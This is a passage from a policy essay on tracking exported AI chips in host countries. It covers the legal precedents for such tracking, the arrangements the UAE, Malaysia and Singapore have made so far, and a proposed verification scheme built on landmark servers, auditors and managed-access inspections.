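In all of these disputes, the threat did not make it lawful to hand over the information. SWIFT needed a treaty, Belgian banks needed a Belgian reporting law, and Chinese auditors needed their regulator's approval. Each arrangement also gave the host country some control over what the United States received. That control probably made the arrangement easier for the host country to accept, but it also created new points where information could be delayed or withheld.

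### How chips differ

A payment record stays accurate after the Treasury has copied it, but a chip registry can be out of date within a day if someone flies the chips elsewhere. Tax evaders can move their money too, but one who leaves a Belgian bank usually needs another bank, which will probably also have to report the account. Chips can be used in a hidden data centre in China without involving another institution that has to report them.

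Late discovery also does more harm with chips than with taxes or audits. If a bank reports an American's account two years late, the IRS can still collect the tax with interest. The PCAOB gives accounting firms a year to correct weaknesses in their quality control before it publishes those weaknesses. If 1,000 chips go missing for a year, somebody may have used them to train a model, and finding the chips will not undo that.

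Some chip operators also have a stronger motive to lie than SWIFT or most banks did. SWIFT had no reason to hide a terrorist's payments, and most banks would rather lose one American customer than pay the 30 per cent tax. An operator that has sold its chips to a smuggler has a strong reason to send a false report. American audit inspectors also deal with companies that may lie, but they mainly check whether the auditor did its job. A similar check of a data centre's paperwork would show that the operator kept records, but not that the chips were there.

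Malaysia resembles Belgium in that Washington mainly suspects companies on its territory rather than the state itself. The Malaysian government can therefore collect reports from operators without investigating itself, although it may not want to scare off data-centre investors. Even a hostile government may allow reporting when it is not the main suspect. Washington broke off FATCA talks with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, but Russia still passed a law that June letting its banks report American customers who consented, because the banks wanted to avoid FATCA's withholding tax. The Russian state had little to hide, since the people under suspicion were American taxpayers.

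In China, the suspected user of a chip may be the army or a state laboratory, and the ministry that would have to approve an inspection is part of the same state. The audit protocol is the nearest precedent, because inspectors saw papers on state-owned companies. But China's own regulators also want to catch accounting fraud, whereas no part of the Chinese government has an obvious interest in showing American officials how its weapons laboratories use computers. India's acceptance of guards on its American supercomputer is also a weak precedent, because the Indian government wanted to show that it was using the machine to forecast the weather.

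China could also keep its most sensitive companies out of the audit deal. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs, but leaving also put their future audits beyond the reach of American inspectors. China could similarly open some commercial data centres to chip inspections and do its military computing on Chinese-made or smuggled chips. Inspectors who found no violations at the open sites would then learn little about military computing, the use that worries Washington most.

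The United States has less leverage over chips that have already arrived. A bank loses 30 per cent of each new payment, and a listed company needs access to the exchange every trading day. A data centre in Shanghai can keep running its chips for years after BIS refuses the next licence, though it may lose repairs and software updates. China is also trying to replace American chips, and in 2025 its regulators reportedly told large companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's, so a threat to withhold chips works badly there.

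## Designing a tracking regime that host countries can lawfully accept

The United States settled its disputes over payment records, bank accounts and audits by letting the host government control some of the information that left its territory. A few governments have begun to make similar arrangements for AI chips. But a host government can waive only its own objections, not those of a data centre's landlord, operator or tenants.

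*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by whose cooperation they require. A foreign state can study satellite images, customs records and large payments without asking anyone. It needs the host's approval to inspect a data centre, and chip manufacturers' cooperation to use location signals.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest. In May 2025 it announced a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to cooperate on customer checks. American companies would operate the data centres, and only large US cloud firms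 and approved providers could use the computing power.

G42 has also offered US officials a live view of its American chips, which it calls a Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that tracks every workload and every "token", the small unit of text a language model reads or writes. G42 says the framework will verify where the chips are and who physically controls them. The US State Department was more cautious in April 2026, saying that G42's secure computing environment was operational but that G42 and its American partners were still exploring the shared view, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). These accounts all come from G42 or the two governments, which have an interest in the project's success.

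The UAE's consent removes the sovereignty objection to such a system, but it makes the tenant's position worse. A European company running computing jobs in Abu Dhabi would expose far more to American officials than a location check reveals, and the UAE's consent does not give the company a legal basis for that disclosure under the GDPR.

In return, the UAE had received its first shipment of chips by May 2026, and in July the United States moved it to Country Group A:5, the EAR's list of close partners. The UAE still faces a separate licence requirement under the November rule.

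Saudi Arabia's terms are less clear. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing these requirements. Publication would also help tenants, who can't agree to reporting requirements they haven't been told about.

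The EU has only stated plans to buy at least $40 billion of US AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). The United States promises only to "endeavour to facilitate" exports once these requirements are in place. *What the US-EU 40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that this does not guarantee equal access for all 27 member states. Because the joint statement only sets out plans, it is also not the kind of agreement that gives a foreign order legal force under Article 48 of the GDPR.

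Malaysia's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, signed in October 2025, has the strictest wording but is not in force. Article 5.2, in the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia*, would require Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its own regulatory process. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, soon played this down in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), saying that the article merely provides for cooperation, subject to Malaysian law. Article 5.2 does not give the United States a right to inspect data centres or receive their records.

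In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the deal had reduced. The Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then called the agreement "null and void", according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). The agreement was still unratified in late November, although Malaysia was citing its early signature in talks over new tariffs, as VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* reports. Malaysia had accepted the export-control terms in return for tariff relief, so it lost much of its reason to carry them out when the tariffs fell. An agreement that rewards chip security with easier chip licences would be less exposed to changes in tariffs.

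None of these published texts settles who may see which records. A workable agreement would name the host-country agency that collects them, set a notice period for visits and limit how the US government may use the results.

### Checks by the host's own officials

Inspections by Malaysian officers under Malaysian law do not raise the question of foreign enforcement, and Malaysia already does some of this work. In November 2026, MITI said it was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The ministry also said visits to data centres hosting Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary were part of its regular monitoring.

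The same article reports that Malaysian rules do not require data centres to reveal their end users. Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysian officers could therefore find that chips are missing but might not learn who rents the rest. They may also be reluctant to look, since the government wants the investment. To reduce that risk, an agreement could let BIS choose which serial numbers the officers check, much as American audit inspectors choose which files to read in China.

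Singapore combines host control with American visits. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that the government knows how advanced chips are deployed in local data centres and can help the US check them there, but does not enforce other countries' export controls, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. This lets American officers verify chips without committing Singapore to punish violations of the EAR. But Singapore can vouch only for chips that arrive there. It accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue, yet only about 1 per cent of the chips are used there.

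Thailand and Indonesia would need more preparation. An ISEAS researcher told CNA that Thailand has not fully implemented its export-control framework, while Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*). Their officers may have no clear legal duty to enforce when a chip leaves the country.

### Auditors and contracts

An independent auditor can keep commercial secrets from both governments and report only whether it found a problem. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit such auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. If BIS and the host country accredited them jointly, that would weaken the objection that the auditors enforce US law for BIS, and the host country's law could give them a right of entry.

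Auditors could also check whether sellers investigate their customers properly. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as moderately effective. An auditor paid by the client it audits has a reason to overlook problems, so the two governments should assign auditors rather than let operators choose them.

Contracts can create rights that no treaty provides, but they bind only the companies that sign them. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to share some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, according to The Straits Times. CSIS favours voluntary verification that gives participating companies simpler access to American technology.

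### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country gives another state special legal rights over the data. Estonia and Luxembourg created the best-known example with a 2017 treaty. Estonia keeps backups of important government records in a Luxembourg data centre, and Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's consent to enter Estonia's area.

Other countries have extended the idea to companies. A 2018 Bahraini law allows a foreign customer's data in a Bahraini data centre to remain subject to the law of the customer's home state. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let a foreign state's law apply to some data centres or to customer data inside them.

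This could help or hurt chip tracking, depending on which state gets the rights. If a host gave China such rights over a Chinese tenant's area, neither BIS nor the host's own officers could easily inspect the chips there. If the host instead let US export law apply in an American-run hall, BIS officers could work there lawfully. The UAE already accepts something similar at Abu Dhabi airport, where American customs officers enforce US law and inspect travellers before they board. For chips, the arrangement would cover only the halls the host agreed to include, and European tenants might avoid those halls to stay outside American jurisdiction.

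### Reporting a result instead of the data

A landmark server can give BIS a signed yes or no instead of a chip's coordinates. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried the same approach for nuclear inspections, starting in the late 1990s. They developed instruments that measured secret plutonium parts behind a barrier and showed inspectors only a red or green light, but the project ended before the instruments entered regular use.

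The host and the United States could each control one of the landmark servers, and a location certificate could require both signatures. Avellar and Grunewald warn that somebody who takes over a landmark server can falsify its timings, but an attacker would then need to take over both. Either government could still withhold its signature unfairly, so a failed check should lead to a visit, not an automatic penalty.

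The servers are cheap compared with the chips. CSIS estimates that 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about $25,000 each. Developers have built a basic prototype for Nvidia's H100, but joint control would be new.

Detailed logs can stay with the operator until there is evidence of diversion. So that the host regulator can detect any later rewriting, the operator sends it a cryptographic fingerprint each day, a short number calculated from the whole log that changes if anybody alters an entry. With a common refinement, the operator can later reveal one entry and prove that it was in the original log without revealing the others. The fingerprint can't expose an entry that was false when it was first recorded.

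Attestation lets a chip sign a statement about its identity or the software running on it. Scher and Thiergart discuss combining it with secure areas of a processor, where approved code can examine private data and release only an agreed result. For example, the code might inspect a tenant's job and report only that it is a recommender system. The tenant would still have to permit the inspection.

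Current Nvidia chips offer such secure areas, but Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a data-centre operator always has.

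A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An operator could prove that its log contains 2,000 different licensed serial numbers, and that covered Chinese companies rent no more than 757 H100s in total, without naming any customer. An ordinary server could probably produce such a proof within minutes. The proof would not show that the log was accurate, so inspectors would still have to check the log against the machines.

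Proving what happened during AI training is much harder. In 2024 a system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Large language models have many thousands of times more parameters and train for many steps. Another 2024 system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a trained 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, which is fast enough to check samples of a tenant's work but not all of it.

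### Managed access

Some checks require a person in the data hall. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar conflict between inspection and secrecy. A member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. Under rules called managed access, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also let inspectors choose a sample of buildings to enter instead of opening every one. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hid is not used for a forbidden purpose.

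Data centre staff could cover other customers' cages and turn off the screens during an inspection. The inspector would choose servers at random, read their labels and have the chips sign a new number, without opening any files. This would protect tenants' secrets with little loss of detection, provided the inspector controls which servers are checked.

The convention's timetable would be too slow for chips. The inspected state may wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives before letting it into the site, which is enough time to fly missing chips back from Shanghai. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so experience with managed access comes mainly from exercises and routine visits.

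### An operator in Johor with a tenant in the EU

Suppose a Malaysian operator in Johor wants to buy 2,000 AI chips and rent 200 of them as bare metal to a public hospital in Portugal, which will train a model on patients' scans. Suppose also that Malaysia and the United States have signed a chip-security agreement and that Malaysia has passed a regulation to carry it out, though neither exists today.

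BIS licenses the sale on condition that the operator joins the Malaysian scheme. The operator puts location checks and visits into its contracts with the landlord and the hospital. The hospital's contract states that no check may open the scans, code or model. Because the hospital is sending patient data outside the EU, it also needs standard contractual clauses, unless the European Commission has found Malaysian data protection adequate. An auditor confirms that the hospital has no Chinese parent company, which requires no private details about patients or employees.

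Every day, two landmark servers in Malaysia send challenges to the chips through management hardware that the tenant does not control. MITI runs one server, and an auditor approved by both governments runs the other. The operator keeps a log of rack positions, reply times and technicians' names, and sends MITI the results and a hash of the log. Once a month, MITI tells BIS how many chips passed. It also reports the serial number of any chip that has failed for seven days in a row. A passing result shows that a chip is not in China, but it could still be in nearby Singapore or Batam.

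Suppose 40 chips stop responding. After a week, the operator reveals only those chips' log entries and shows that ten are out for repair. The auditor arrives within 48 hours to look for the other 30 and tests 59 randomly chosen chips elsewhere in the building, without accessing the hospital's disks. If dummies had replaced 5 per cent of the inventory, a sample of that size would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

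If the auditor can't find the 30 chips, MITI sends BIS their serial numbers and the time each one last responded. Malaysian customs can investigate whether somebody exported them without a Malaysian permit. BIS can refuse further licences or start adding the operator to the Entity List.

| Party | What it learns | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| MITI | Daily results and fingerprints; the log entries of chips that fail | The new Malaysian regulation |
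| BIS | Monthly totals, failed serial numbers and audit findings | The intergovernmental agreement and the export licence |
| Auditor | Labels, signed replies and the ownership of tenants | The Malaysian regulation and the operator's contracts |
| Nvidia | Which of its chips the operator bought, but not the daily results | The sales contract |
| Operator | The full log and the tenants' billing records | Its ownership of the chips and the rental contracts |
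| Hospital | Which checks affect its machines and who receives the results | The rental contract |

The operator also stores the patients' scans, but only on the hospital's instructions under Article 28 of the GDPR. Nobody in the tracking scheme receives the scans.

Under this design, chips could be gone for about nine days before an auditor starts looking for them, and unpowered chips could not be verified until an inspection. A shorter deadline would produce more false alarms, since operators often turn machines off. The scheme also would not show what the hospital trains. That omission is reasonable for a hospital with 200 chips, but a larger tenant whose clients are unclear should have to submit billing records or accept a workload check.

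Some of this exists already. Nvidia has location software, Malaysia requires export permits, and MITI visits data centres. The missing parts are mostly legal and institutional: the agreement, the Malaysian duty to keep logs, the jointly controlled servers and the accredited auditors.

### The case for overriding objections

A supporter of tougher methods could object that smugglers don't consent. Inspectors who visit only declared sites may miss the important one, just as the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the 1980s. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from this that inspectors need information from many sources. A signed certificate from Johor would not reveal a hidden data centre in China, and nor would a well-run inspection there.

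This is a serious limit, but overriding the law would not remove it. BIS can't send an officer into a Chinese data centre against Beijing's will, however much pressure it puts on chip buyers. It can block sales, and it can look for the site with satellite images, customs data and financial records, though a state can hide a data centre underground or disguise its purchases. Reliable checks in cooperative countries still help by showing which chips are missing and where they were last seen.

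The objection about time is stronger. Malaysia's trade agreement was still unratified 13 months after it was signed. In April 2024 G42 and Microsoft signed an assurance agreement developed with both governments, but the first major chip shipment came two years later. By contrast, Singapore offered to facilitate American checks one day after BIS released its November rule, and by the day after that, Malaysia was telling operators to comply. On 25 November Malaysia's second finance minister said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia also promised to tell data centres not to serve companies that the United States had blacklisted.

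Dependence on American chips can produce quick promises to comply. The cost of complying may also be bearable. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in its worst case, the curbs would lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, in an economy growing at about 5 per cent. Washington would be foolish to wait for a perfect treaty before using this dependence as leverage.

A minister's promise does not let an inspector enter a private building, give an EU tenant a legal basis for sharing personal data, or create a Malaysian duty to name end users. Singapore offered its consent under pressure. American pressure is therefore most useful for obtaining the permissions and local laws that make a check possible. While governments negotiate, BIS can attach contract terms to new licences so that operators don't have to go unmonitored for years.

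### The long-term cost of pressure

In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules for weapons exports, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. A single listed American part could bring a whole foreign satellite under the rules. The French-led manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by selling "ITAR-free" satellites, supposedly without such parts. One of them, Chinasat 6B, flew on a Chinese rocket in 2007.

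Todd Tiahrt, who voted for the 1998 measure as a congressman, now calls it a warning against the Chip Security Act. He argues in Townhall that the satellite controls helped foreign competitors and that Congress took nearly 15 years to reform them. By the industry's figures, the American share of satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from roughly 60 to 40 per cent between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the US Air Force, companies blamed the rules for about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales.

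The fall in market share was measured, whereas companies estimated their own lost sales. The telecoms crash of 2001, which reduced orders, and improvements by European manufacturers also contributed to the decline. Avoiding American parts was also harder than advertised. In 2013 the US parts maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unauthorised exports, including parts that ended up in supposedly ITAR-free satellites.

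AI chips are harder to replace than satellite parts. CSIS suggests that chip companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit if buyers lose trust in American products. But a French-designed chip would probably still fall under the direct product rule. A buyer who wants to avoid US control altogether has to look mainly to China.

Chinese companies are competing more successfully at home. Tiahrt reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those sales followed years of American restrictions and Chinese pressure to buy local products, so they provide little evidence about whether a location check would drive away a Malaysian buyer.

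The evidence from other countries is weaker still. The American trade group TechNet warns that foreign governments could respond to chip tracking by requiring local alternatives, but it names none that has. CSIS compares the risk to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidering the American F-35 fighter, partly over concerns about US control through software, though cost and politics also affected those decisions. By contrast, the UAE has accepted unusually close monitoring and continues to buy American chips, but it got privileged access in return, which a Malaysian operator may not get.

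Mandatory tracking has barely begun, so nobody can yet measure how it affects chip sales. The satellite case suggests that any loss of sales would build slowly and be hard to reverse once foreign suppliers had found customers. Washington can therefore get better terms from host countries now than it could after their operators had found other chips.
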